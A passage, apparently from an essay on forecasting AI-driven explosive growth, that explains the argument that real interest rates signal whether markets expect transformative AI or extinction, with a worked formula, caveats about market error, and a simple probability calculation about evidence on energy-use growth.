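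Bond markets might contain another forecast, from investors with far more money at stake. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that expecting either explosive growth or human extinction should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be rich soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to die soon. A simple version of the argument is

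r = ρ + η × g + δ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, g is the expected growth in consumption per person, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. With ρ at 1%, η at 1.5 and no risk of extinction, growth of 1.5% a year gives an interest rate of about 3%, while growth of 15% gives more than 23%. Long-term real rates in the United States were under 2% in early 2023. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that markets did not expect such powerful AI within thirty years.

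The effect is much smaller if investors think explosive growth is merely possible. Suppose they see a 20% chance of a boom so large that a repaid dollar would mean almost nothing to them. They would then want about 2.2 percentage points of extra interest a year on a ten-year loan, but only 0.7 points on a thirty-year loan. Government borrowing or a change in central bank policy could easily hide the smaller effect.

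The argument also assumes that savers expect to share in the boom. Workers who expected to lose their jobs might save more, which would push interest rates down. But companies that expected robots to pay for themselves within months would want to borrow enormous sums, which would push rates up.

Markets might also be wrong. An investor who expects explosive growth in fifteen years could wait a long time for other investors to agree. Low rates in 2023 are therefore good evidence that investors weren't expecting explosive growth, but much weaker evidence that it won't happen. They also can't reflect what investors have learned about AI since then.

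Anyone who disagrees with the market can borrow at a fixed rate instead of making a bet. They get the money now and repay it later, when explosive growth might have made that money worth much less to them.

### From possible to likely

Binder's growth rates cannot replace these forecasts because the calculations show what is possible, but not how likely it is. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, made this point in the objection quoted earlier.

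Still, evidence that a twentyfold rise in energy use is possible can convince a sceptic that it is more likely. Suppose a sceptic sees a 50% chance that an automated economy could physically expand fast enough for such a rise within two decades and, if it could, a one-in-three chance that people would invest enough and allow the construction. The combined chance is about 17%. If Binder's work raises the first figure to 90%, the combined chance rises to 30%. Further evidence about factories and power stations could raise it only to 33%, because the remaining doubt is about whether people would invest enough and allow the construction.
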